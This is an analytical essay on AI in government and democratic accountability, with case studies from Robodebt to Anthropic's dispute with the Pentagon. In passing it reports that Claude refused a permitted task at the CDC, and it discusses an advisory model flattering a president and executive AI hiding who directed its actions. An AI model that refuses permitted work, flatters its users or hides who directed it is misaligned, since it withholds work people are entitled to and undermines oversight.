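Rozenshtein thinks the difficulty of managing federal agencies has limited presidents more than the Constitution has. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. One person can't follow what nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies are doing, and those employees can delay an order, misread it or never hear of it.

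His fifth mechanism would use a "cognitive proxy" for the president to solve the problem. Developers would train a model, which he nicknames TrumpGPT, on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, giving more weight to recent ones. Agencies would run their memos and recommendations through it. In the strictest version, officials would have to consult it before acting.

The president could then have a position on every issue. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most studious president can attend to only 20 or 30 major issues. A model could derive his position on a wetlands permit from what he has said about energy, and on organic food labels from his farm policy. To keep the model accurate, aides would occasionally show him a sample of its decisions and feed his corrections back into it. An abstract of the argument for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) describes a branch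 of government that "thinks with the President's mind". In the benefits example, one model could rank the rules for repeal, comment on the draft and recommend the threshold.

Rozenshtein also gives a real but much cruder example. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, used the language model Llama to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email offering them deferred resignation. He argues that a model able to judge from an email whether someone's work is essential could also look for signs of disloyalty. But he later called the team a shambles and said he did not know how far it had got with a second round of emails.

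Jack Goldsmith, the law professor who interviewed Rozenshtein that December, doubted that a model could learn preferences that keep changing. After American forces struck a suspected drug boat twice in September 2025, Trump said he would not have wanted the second strike, and a model might not have predicted that. Rozenshtein conceded that AI would add least in such prominent cases, where senior people already try to work out what the president wants, and most in obscure offices where nobody tries. The model also only has to follow the president better than the officials who decide now, so it can sometimes be wrong.

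Goldsmith was also very sceptical that the US government could build this within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed about the complete version, but replied that even a 10 per cent more powerful presidency would be a very big change. An increase of that size is much easier to believe than the complete version.

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, expects the bigger change to come from information moving up to the president. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a single system in the Oval Office that would draw on every agency's data and advise on decisions. If its advice flattered the president, it would create an echo chamber at the top of the government. If he simply followed the advice, he might be giving up judgement that the Constitution requires him to exercise. Justice Department lawyers have concluded, for instance, that only the president may decide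 whether to approve a bill.

Both designs would give great power to the people who maintain the model. If the proxy settles two million matters a year and the president reviews 20 a week, he will see about one in 2,000, chosen by an aide. That aide, or the contractor who edits the standing instructions, may have more influence over wetlands permits than the president. A stronger presidency could therefore leave much of its power with a few unelected staff, which is closer to Crouch's small elite than to one-man rule.

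### What human officials do besides obey

When Richard Nixon's White House drew up an enemies list, the heads of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service declined to base tax audits on it. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) explains that the president could have fired both, but that they believed they had their own duty to carry out the law.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes four structural risks, one of which is less resistance to unlawful or unpopular orders. American law protects officials who refuse to break it, but those protections have no effect on an AI system built to obey.

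O'Keefe and colleagues also expect fewer leaks. Americans learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Developers will design executive AI to keep secrets, so officials may come to prefer it for their most controversial work.

AI could act too fast for the courts as well. If an agency stops 100,000 payments overnight, a judge may order it to restore them a month later, but some claimants will have lost their homes by then, and compensation from the federal government is hard to win. The last risk is that nobody can tell who acted. People can usually find out whether an officer at the door works for the government, but an AI system could break into a rival politician's email without revealing who directed it.

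A government could design its AI systems to avoid much of this. It could require them to comply automatically with court orders or to alert Congress to apparent abuses, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose research on both ideas. It could also log every order the systems receive, which would leave a much fuller record than officials leave when they settle matters in person. But a president has little reason to ask for features that restrain him, so Congress would probably have to make them a condition of funding.

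### The democratic case for a firmer grip

Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that liking this kind of power came down to whether one liked dictatorship. "Why dictatorship?" Goldsmith replied. "The president's elected."

Unelected officials can slow down an elected president's policies. Suppose a candidate promises to pay disability claims within a month and wins. Two years later, claims still take six months, because some offices reinterpreted the instruction, others lost it among older procedures, and a few managers thought it unwise. The people who voted for faster payments can't remove the officials responsible for the delay. Bureaucratic friction has prevented illegal audits, but it also delays lawful policies that a majority wanted.

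This argument is a serious reply to Crouch, who complained that elections change too little because the real decisions are made elsewhere. If AI carried out a president's programme in every government office, elections would matter more. Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* sets out the same reasoning for agency heads, that the president's power to fire them puts their agencies under his control and so under the voters' control. According to Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies*, the Court similarly held in 2026 that officials with executive power must remain accountable to the president. AI could also treat similar claimants alike, whereas in a human office the outcome may depend on which official handles the case. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that helping a president to carry out his agenda has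 significant benefits.

Rozenshtein's first reply is that people should imagine the other party's president with the same power. That is prudent, but a majority might reasonably accept the risk in return for a government that keeps its promises. His second, more fundamental reply is that, on one view of democracy, the balance between the president, Congress and permanent officials expresses the public's will, so a president who overrides the others may be less democratic even though he won the election.

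The three conditions for democratic delegation show how much of the case for tighter control survives.

Authorisation covers a president who openly orders faster payments within the law. It covers a proxy that infers his view on organic labels much less well, because he has never publicly taken one and Congress may have given that decision to someone else. Human deputies guess at the president's wishes too, but Congress can question a deputy about the guess. An election also doesn't authorise everything the winner wants. Nixon carried 49 of the 50 states in 1972, but that election was not a vote on whether he should have his enemies audited.

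The proxy does worst on contestability. Unlike a published threshold, instructions that a claimant has never seen are hard for her to challenge, and she can hardly get a fresh hearing from an officer who has to consult the same model. Better accuracy would not settle the matter because, as *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out, accuracy and efficiency don't explain why the people who control a system are entitled to make the decision.

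AI could make delegated power easier to revoke if a new president can simply replace the system's standing instructions. But an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can't take over the system's work, like a ministry that can't take over its contractor's work.

So the democratic argument supports using AI to carry out published instructions, provided that the president can't rewrite the governing laws alone and his model doesn't control appeals. It only weakly supports using AI to predict his wishes in private, which is what Rozenshtein's proxy would mostly do.

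### When nobody has captured the system

Citizens can lose their say even when the system serves no president, company or faction. Danaher, a legal philosopher, uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information used to make decisions, which limits how people can take part in those decisions. He doesn't mean that computers seize power, and he thinks such systems can do a lot of good, for example by catching tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss.

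He distinguishes two complaints about them. The first is that governments and companies collect people's data in secret. He worries more about the second, opacity, which means the reasoning may be too complicated for people to follow even if nobody hides anything.

Danaher's argument adapts one by the philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If good results make a government legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get them, then it seems those people should rule. Estlund objects that a government must justify its coercion in terms that the people under it can understand. Danaher applies this objection to algorithms, arguing that decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are excellent.

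Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is room, so books may sit beside saucepans. The workers understand that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software. A benefits office could end up the same way. Its caseworkers would know that the model predicts who is able to work, but not why a particular applicant was refused.

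One might object that there is always an elite behind the software, namely the people who commissioned and programmed it. Danaher replies that a system can develop beyond what its makers understand, and that rule by programmers would be no more legitimate than rule by the system. He also doubts that human review would solve the problem. Reviewers may be unable to understand the system, and if a few experts can, everyone else has to trust them.

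His standard may be too strict. American courts can't observe an official's thoughts, so they examine how the agency reached its decision and what reasons it gave. A claimant mostly needs to know which facts counted against her and whether correcting a wrong one would change the result. An agency can tell her this if it uses a simple published formula, and sometimes if it uses a complicated model and reruns the case with the corrected fact. Today's language models can also write explanations, unlike most of the data-mining systems Danaher discussed in 2016, but a fluent explanation may have little to do with what produced the decision.

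Capture and opacity need different remedies. A clearer explanation of a police robot that openly obeys one man would protect nobody, and putting parliament in charge of a benefits model that no one understands would not make it easier to understand. But opacity makes capture easier, because caseworkers who have stopped asking why the model refuses people benefits are unlikely to notice when somebody changes its instructions.

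## What have governments' uses of AI shown so far?

No government is known to have built the presidential proxy that Rozenshtein imagines. Most government uses of AI are much more mundane. On 14 April 2026, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, published one of the most detailed lists of government AI uses, with 3,611 that agencies had reported for 2025. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them.

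The number of AI uses that US federal agencies report has grown fast, partly because of changes in what they list. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105 per cent in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller rise because it starts from a higher 2024 count. NASA's count alone went from 18 to 425. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to list research projects it used to leave out, and that its actual use had not changed much.

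### What the American list leaves out

The public list of federal AI uses omits some of those that matter most for elite control. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies report nothing, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most research. Agencies may also withhold a use from the public list if the law allows it, but not only to avoid embarrassment. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) adds that the list doesn't cover AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) brought into agencies.

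An agency needs only one entry for each of twenty common uses, however many of its offices rely on that use. One of these uses is generating first drafts of documents, so a department that drafted all its regulations with a chatbot could perhaps report this in one entry, unless it judged the use to be "high-impact".

That label brings extra duties, such as testing the system and telling OMB whether people can appeal. The Biden administration applied its stricter rules to AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration's rules apply when AI is "the principal basis" for the outcome. This test is narrower, because an agency can say that the principal basis was the judgment of the official who read the model's score and signed the form. Brookings found 32 uses that had lost the stricter label since 2024, including nine in Justice Department law enforcement.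 Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all.

Agencies call 445 of their AI uses high-impact. Even among these, more than 85 per cent of the uses already deployed lack some of the risk information that agencies are required to make public.

One entry on the list resembles an early form of Rozenshtein's proxy. At the Administration for Children and Families, which funds programmes for poor families, two AI tools search grants and job descriptions for conflicts with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has suggested using AI more widely to check that agencies follow "presidential direction and presidential intent". So far these tools apply orders that anyone can read, and the democratic case for a strong president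 supports this use of AI best. It gives less support to enforcing the president's intent, which a grant applicant can't look up.

A list of this kind shows where agencies use AI but very little about power. Understanding power requires studying individual cases to find out who controlled the system, who could see how it worked, who could refuse or object, and what corrected it. The fullest answers come from two older scandals, because official inquiries have had time to examine them.

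### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to find people who had been overpaid welfare. The software took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. The scheme used no advanced AI, and a spreadsheet could have done the calculation.

Suppose someone claimed unemployment benefit for six months and then earned A$26,000 in a job over the next six. He owed nothing, because he had no income while claiming. But the software would assign him A$1,000 of income for every fortnight of the year, including those in which he had truthfully reported none, and calculate that he had been overpaid. Before Robodebt, an official would normally have checked with the employer, but now the claimant had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

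When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of about A$751 million.

Two departments controlled Robodebt, and their own lawyers had warned in 2014 that its method of averaging income had no basis in law. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that the proposal went to cabinet without the lawyers' warning and that officials later misled the ombudsman.

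People did object. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for welfare appeals, ruled against the method several times in 2017. The department accepted his rulings for the claimants concerned and never appealed, so no higher court considered the scheme and made a ruling that would have applied to everyone. The tribunal helped the few people who reached it, but everybody else's debts stood. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department about the errors in early 2017, but the scheme ran for more than two years after that.

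A lawsuit stopped the scheme. Legal aid lawyers took Deanna Amato's case to the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. Voters played a part later, when they elected a new government in 2022. It set up the royal commission and, in September 2025, agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their claims afterwards. If a parent had failed to document part of her own contribution, the authority often demanded back the whole year's allowance, so an error of a few hundred euros could leave her owing tens of thousands. It also treated many of these parents as fraudsters and refused them a payment plan, and families lost their homes and savings.

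From 2013 a self-learning model helped to choose which applications officials would examine. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who examined high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score, so the human in the loop knew only that the model had flagged the parent as suspicious.

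The model made the injustice worse and more unequal, but the rule about repaying everything came from the tax authority's reading of a law that parliament had passed. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading for years. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government then counted about 26,000 affected parents. It has since recognised more than 40,000 and promised each at least €30,000.

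Parents had a legal right to object, but some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. In 2017 the national ombudsman found that the tax authority had treated 232 families too harshly. That same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament didn't see it until 2020. Members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept publishing what they found.

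| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's internal warning | 2014 | 2017 |
| First outside finding against the practice | 2017, by a tribunal member | 2017, by the ombudsman |
| Practice ends | 2019 | 2019, when the highest administrative court changed its view |
| Official inquiry reports | 2023 | 2020 |

Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Two months later his party came first in the election, and he stayed on as prime minister. Australian voters could credit a change of government with bringing out the full story, but the Dutch inquiry came from the parliament that was already sitting.

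The warnings from inside give reason to doubt that human officials will restrain a ruler. Palmen, Taylor and the Australian lawyers all saw what was wrong, but most of their colleagues carried on, and the letters still went out. However, the inquiries could prove who had known what, and when, largely because some officials had objected in writing.

### DOGE

Donald Trump set up DOGE on his first day back in office, and the team wanted results within weeks. It sorted employees' emails and used a language model at the Department of Veterans Affairs to decide which contracts were "munchable", meaning the department could do without them.

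ProPublica obtained the code and published an account of it in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote the tool soon after he arrived. The tool gave the model only roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model sometimes made up the rest. It valued some contracts worth about US$35,000 at US$34 million. More than 2,000 contracts ended up on the list. Lavingia said mistakes had been made and nobody should run his code and simply follow its output. The department said its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any.

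Control was about as concentrated here as in any of these cases, because a handful of newcomers answered to the White House and in practice outranked career staff. Outsiders learned very little except through leaks. Agency staff could object, but often at short notice and while worrying about their own jobs. A federal judge barred the team from most Social Security records in the spring of 2025, but in June the Supreme Court restored its access while the case continued.

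Even so, DOGE seems to have automated very little. Lavingia told *Fast Company* that the government was less inefficient than he had expected and that he had hoped for more easy wins. He lost his job soon afterwards. In November 2025, the head of the government's personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow institutions fits this well. A small team with the president's support and good software ran into old databases, legal limits and work that was more complicated than it looked. But the attempt could still have done harm, and it might succeed later. Cancelling a contract is much easier than doing the work it paid for, so a team can use a poor model to dismantle an office long before anyone has a model good enough to run it. Models have also improved a great deal since early 2025.

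### Drafting regulations at the Transportation Department

The Transportation Department, which regulates the safety of aircraft, cars and pipelines, plans to have Google's Gemini write rules. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to ProPublica. Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, said a draft rule shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*. By then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

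Much of a regulation is boilerplate, and the presenter had a point in calling parts of it "word salad". Few people would mind if software wrote the paragraph that explains which statute applies. But officials discover problems during the months they spend working out definitions and deadlines, and producing a draft in 20 minutes skips that stage.

The department's leaders chose the tool and set the pace, while Google trained the model. Staff can see the drafts and may correct them, though probably less often if their superiors want speed. Justin Ubert, who heads a cybersecurity division at the department's transit agency, told a panel that many people see humans as a "choke point" and predicted that humans would end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions". The public can comment once a rule appears, and an airline or a safety group can sue. But the published draft gives the agency's reasons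 without showing how they were written, so a reader would find it hard to tell which ones a person had thought about.

As far as the reporting shows, nothing in this case has yet needed correcting in public. The case is evidence of what officials want to do. Judges will decide whether to accept reasons that a model wrote only when someone sues over an actual rule.

### Albania's AI minister

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, went further than anybody else in presenting AI as a member of the government. His government launched Diella as a chatbot for its online services in January 2025, and on 11 September he named it minister for public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes the announced role as assessing each bid independently, so that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption". A week after the appointment, an animated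 woman representing Diella, in what looked like traditional dress, addressed parliament from a screen.

The president's decree, however, made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human still holds the legal power and parliament can still question him about it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Rama says Diella will eventually work on tenders. Diella's appointment has therefore been mostly a matter of presentation so far.

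Diella's case is still instructive because prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built and controls it, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors moved against eight people in December 2025, including AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy. The prosecutors placed both women under house arrest but had not formally charged them a month later, according to the Kosovan news outlet Koha. A court may still clear them.

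If Diella did judge bids, a company that wanted to win unfairly could bribe someone who maintains the software instead of the officials who would otherwise read them. *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, a critical newsletter from The Albanian Mechanism, adds that AKSHI answers directly to the prime minister's office. An honest AKSHI could reduce corruption in tenders, but the public would have to take its honesty on trust, because a computer's decision looks impartial whoever set it up.

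The only objection known to have reached a court came from Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses. She sued Rama, AKSHI and others for €1 million and asked the judges to suspend the use of her image, the German broadcaster DW reported. Her claim concerns her own likeness and doesn't challenge the idea of an AI minister.

Prosecutors have provided the real check here. They didn't need to understand AI, because they followed contracts and payments as they would with any other agency. They belong to a special unit that Albania set up in 2019, under pressure from the European Union and the United States, and that has since arrested a former president and the mayor of Tirana. Rama has not stopped the unit from investigating AKSHI.

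### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the other cases, the government controlled the system and citizens or officials objected. In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the supplier objected.

Until its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was the only AI company whose model, Claude, the department had cleared for classified work. Anthropic's contract ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

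On the day the deadline expired, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, because one of the laws requires such cases to go straight to the appeals court in Washington.

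The two courts disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | San Francisco (district court) | Washington (appeals court) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin blocks the measures for the time being | |
| 8 April | | Judges refuse to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin strikes the measures down for good | |
| 25 September | | Judges uphold the other designation, 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

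In her injunction of 26 March, Lin called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Her final ruling lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but forbids the government to punish Anthropic by cutting it off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated work (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

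The government's best argument was that it can't see inside the system. Its lawyer told Lin in July that an army can take apart a rifle but not an AI model, and that Anthropic could add an undisclosed restriction with every update. Parloff (2026), who followed the hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reports that the lawyer also mentioned two incidents. Claude had once refused a permitted task at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because of a built-in safeguard, and an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the model's use in a military operation.

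Anthropic's lawyer answered that every leading AI company's models are opaque and that a saboteur would have promised anything rather than argue publicly about the terms. He also pointed out that the department had worked on its risk analysis after announcing the punishment. Lin seemed persuaded, and wondered why agencies kept using a product the government considered so dangerous. In Washington, two of the three judges gave more weight to the danger that a restricted model might shut down during an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also rejected the retaliation claim.

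By 20 November the full appeals court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, the Korean journalist 정 (2026), citing the BBC, reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, later than planned because so many systems contained it, and had expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. A supplier's refusal therefore caused the government some months of delay and some trouble, but did not stop the military from using AI. It would protect citizens only if the other suppliers refused too.

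It isn't obvious which side a democrat should support. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that decides what an army may do with its tools has some of the power that Crouch worried about in global firms. That worry would be serious if the Pentagon had been unable to manage without Claude, but it could use other suppliers, and it did. The punishment of Anthropic is more troubling than the loss of the contract, because other companies will remember it when a government asks them for something they would rather not provide. A company and a cabinet secretary were negotiating over whether the military may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale, a question that Congress could settle by law.

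### Do any of these cases amount to post-democracy?

In nearly all of these cases, a small group controlled a system that the people it affected could not inspect. The public usually found out through reporters, lawsuits or an inquiry, and less often through the channels governments had set up for this, such as OMB's list, which would not have revealed the munchable contracts.

But a small group always runs a government office. To be evidence of post-democratic rule, a case would have to show that the group had removed decisions from public control, and none of these cases does.

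Robodebt and the Dutch scandal come closest to a lasting injustice, yet both grew out of policies that many voters liked. Dutch politicians had demanded tougher checks in 2013 after a gang used Bulgarian migrants to defraud the benefits system. An Australian minister warned on television in 2016 that people with welfare debts might go to prison. These governments were responding to the majority at the expense of a minority with little money or legal help. That is a grave failure of democracy, but it differs from the one Crouch describes, in which the majority loses its influence over government.

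DOGE carried out the wishes of a president who had campaigned on cutting the government. Several judges thought he exceeded his powers, but that does not show that a hidden elite made his decisions. The transport department's plan also comes from officials the president appointed and his successor can replace. In Albania, Diella has decided too little to be much evidence. If it did choose the winners of tenders while AKSHI controlled it and the courts declined to examine how those choices were made, the case for calling that post-democratic would be much stronger.

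Governments could also still undo what they had done. Australia returned to checking people's income, and the Pentagon removed a model it had built into its systems. In each case, enough people remained who knew how to do the work or could install something else. These governments still depended on their own staff and could replace any AI system they relied on.

However, these cases can't show that post-democratic AI is absent elsewhere. Each became known because an official left a memo, an engineer talked, a company made its dispute public or a prosecutor obtained the accounts. A government that had replaced such people with obedient AI would have fewer scandals, so its record would probably look better than Australia's.

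## Do existing measures of democracy detect a loss of citizens' influence?

A government may have a clean record because it behaved well or because nobody saw its misconduct. When different situations produce the same visible evidence, they are called observationally equivalent. Post-democracy is especially hard to recognise because its institutions keep working as they would in a democracy.

Suppose two governments each propose to cut disability benefits. In both countries, parliament debates and passes the cut, and a court hears a challenge and rejects it. In the first country, members of parliament would have voted the cut down if enough voters had objected. In the second, a few ministers and company heads had already decided on the cut and would have found a way to make it even if voters had objected. Few voters objected in either country, so the bill, the votes and the judgment are the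 same, and the governments differ only in what they would have done if the public had disagreed with them.

An observer can try to get around this in two ways. She can ask experts on each country whether parliament could really have refused, which is roughly how the main democracy indices work. Or she can collect cases in which the public and the elite disagreed and see who got their way.

### How V-Dem turns opinions into scores

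V-Dem's scores rest on the judgment of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) explains that these experts mostly answer narrow questions and never rate "democracy" as a whole. For example, they judge whether the legislature would be likely to investigate if the executive did something illegal. They answer on a short scale, usually from 0 to 4, with a written definition for each point.

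Usually five or more experts answer each question for each country. Some are stricter than others, so a statistical model estimates how each one uses the scale and adjusts for it. The model also gives less weight to an expert whose ratings go up when everyone else's go down. It produces a best estimate and a range around it that is wider when the experts disagree.

V-Dem then combines the answers into indices. Its Electoral Democracy Index has five parts. Three come mainly from experts (free association, free expression and clean elections), and two are matters of fact (how many adults may vote, and whether voters choose the people in office). The index averages two scores, one from adding the parts and one from multiplying them. A country with a lively press but sham elections does badly on the second score, because one part close to zero makes the whole product small. The Liberal Democracy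 Index adds civil liberties and the limits that courts and the legislature place on the executive.

In principle, this method could detect post-democracy. V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy requires elected officials to hold power in fact as well as in law, and an expert on a country's parliament may well know that its inquiries never change anything. V-Dem also asks how far political power depends on wealth, which is close to Crouch's complaint, but the answers go into a separate egalitarian index that gets much less attention. But experts can rate only what they can find out. A political scientist who follows the benefits debate from the press gallery has no special knowledge of what the ministers and company heads agreed beforehand.

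### Have the experts just become gloomier?

In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether the worldwide decline in V-Dem's scores was real. News coverage of democratic backsliding had increased enormously, and they suspected it had made the experts who assign the scores harsher. They looked for indicators that need little judgment. Incumbents were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had fallen slightly, if anything. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who reached a term limit tried to get around it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were being killed.

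They also considered whether leaders had merely become subtler. They answered that a leader who manipulates the press and the courts does it to stay in power, so if leaders had become better at it, they should be winning more elections, but they weren't.

Knutsen and his colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied with several tests. If experts had become more pessimistic in general, scores should have fallen almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, 11 improved and more than 100 did neither. Experts can also revise their old ratings, so some of the newly pessimistic ones should have lowered their scores for earlier years. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts changed any rating, and those who did showed no tendency towards pessimism.

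Knutsen and colleagues also challenge the idea that factual indicators are neutral. When two people coded the same elections for one of the datasets that Little and Meng used, they agreed on average 83 per cent of the time. Even accurate coding can mislead. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, adopted term limits while he was consolidating his power, and the Little and Meng index counts term limits in a country's favour. Knutsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of an objective measure that counts a country as democratic if it has "democratic" in its name, so that every coder would classify North Korea as a democracy.

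Neither side has fully answered the other. The V-Dem researchers admit that if all of a country's experts became stricter at once, their model would probably fail to correct for it. Little and Meng point out in their rejoinder, *What we do and do not know about democratic backsliding*, that none of their critics disputes the finding that electoral competition has held up.

This dispute matters less for detecting post-democracy, because Little and Meng's inference works for a leader like Orbán, who needs his own party to win, but not for an elite that gets what it wants whichever party wins. A bank or an AI company in that position has no reason to care whether incumbents lose, so governments could change at a healthy rate while voters decided less and less. In Greece, for example, each change of government after 2011 would have counted as a success if democracy were measured by incumbents'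 defeats.

Expert ratings can at least fall in such a country, but the problem the V-Dem researchers acknowledge could also make them too generous. If the experts all relied on the same AI systems to summarise parliamentary debates and court rulings, and those summaries favoured the government, the experts' ratings might drift upwards together without the model detecting it.

### A large fall with the elections unchanged

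The newest V-Dem data cover 2025. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. It finds 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic, and puts democracy for the average person in the world back at its 1978 level. V-Dem's steering committee described the same data much more calmly, writing that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Both descriptions are right, because the 1978 comparison gives more weight to populous countries, several of which have declined, while the committee's comparison counts Fiji and India equally.

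International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) also documents declines in press freedom, the credibility of elections and the effectiveness of legislatures. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because International IDEA takes many of its indicators from V-Dem.

The United States had by far the largest fall of any country in 2025.

| V-Dem score for the United States (0 to 1) | 2024 | 2025 |
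|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Electoral Democracy Index | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Limits that the legislature places on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Limits that courts place on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |

V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 liberal score, and the fall is far larger than this uncertainty. None of the fall came from the quality of elections, because experts rate it only in election years and the 2025 scores still used the 2024 ratings. The midterm elections of November 2026 will count for the first time in the next edition.

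The index dropped by about a quarter even though the Constitution was unchanged and Congress still met. This is the best evidence that an expert index can register a loss of democratic substance while the form survives. But the experts had plenty of information to work from, including the details set out in hundreds of lawsuits. Nord and colleagues describe how Congress passed 49 laws in 2025, nearly all of them minor, while the president signed 225 executive orders and cancelled spending that Congress had approved.

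An elite with better tools might leave much less evidence that citizens had lost influence. Legislators could hold as many hearings as before and question officials sharply, but rely on briefings from AI systems that omit awkward subjects. An expert rating whether the legislature investigates the executive would see the hearings and give it a good score.

### Two indices designed with AI in mind

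CORDA, a pilot index from 2026, is an attempt to score countries' vulnerability to democratic backsliding made worse by AI. It covers 27 countries and combines 29 indicators about AI with 88 about the general health of democracy. The indicators fall under five headings: economic inequality, the information people receive, splits within the elite, the state's capacity to regulate, and polarisation. Denmark came first with 86.2 points and China last with 28.6.

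Much of that ranking follows from the index's design. Three-quarters of the indicators measure democratic health in general, and the designers included them so that an authoritarian state would score worse than a democracy with the same AI. Denmark's large lead over China is therefore unsurprising. A post-democratic country would also benefit from these indicators, because its institutions would still look healthy.

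The scores also depend on how one averages the five headings. CORDA uses the ordinary average, which lets a country make up for one bad result with four good ones. The geometric average, which multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root, penalises uneven scores. A hypothetical country that scores 90 on four headings and 40 on the fifth has an ordinary average of 80, which puts it ahead of a country scoring 78 on everything. Its geometric average is about 76.5, which puts it behind. New Zealand, which scores relatively badly on polarisation, drops from 10th to 19th of the 27 countries under the geometric average. The choice between the two depends on whether four strong defences can make up for a weak one, and nobody has enough experience of AI-assisted backsliding to know.

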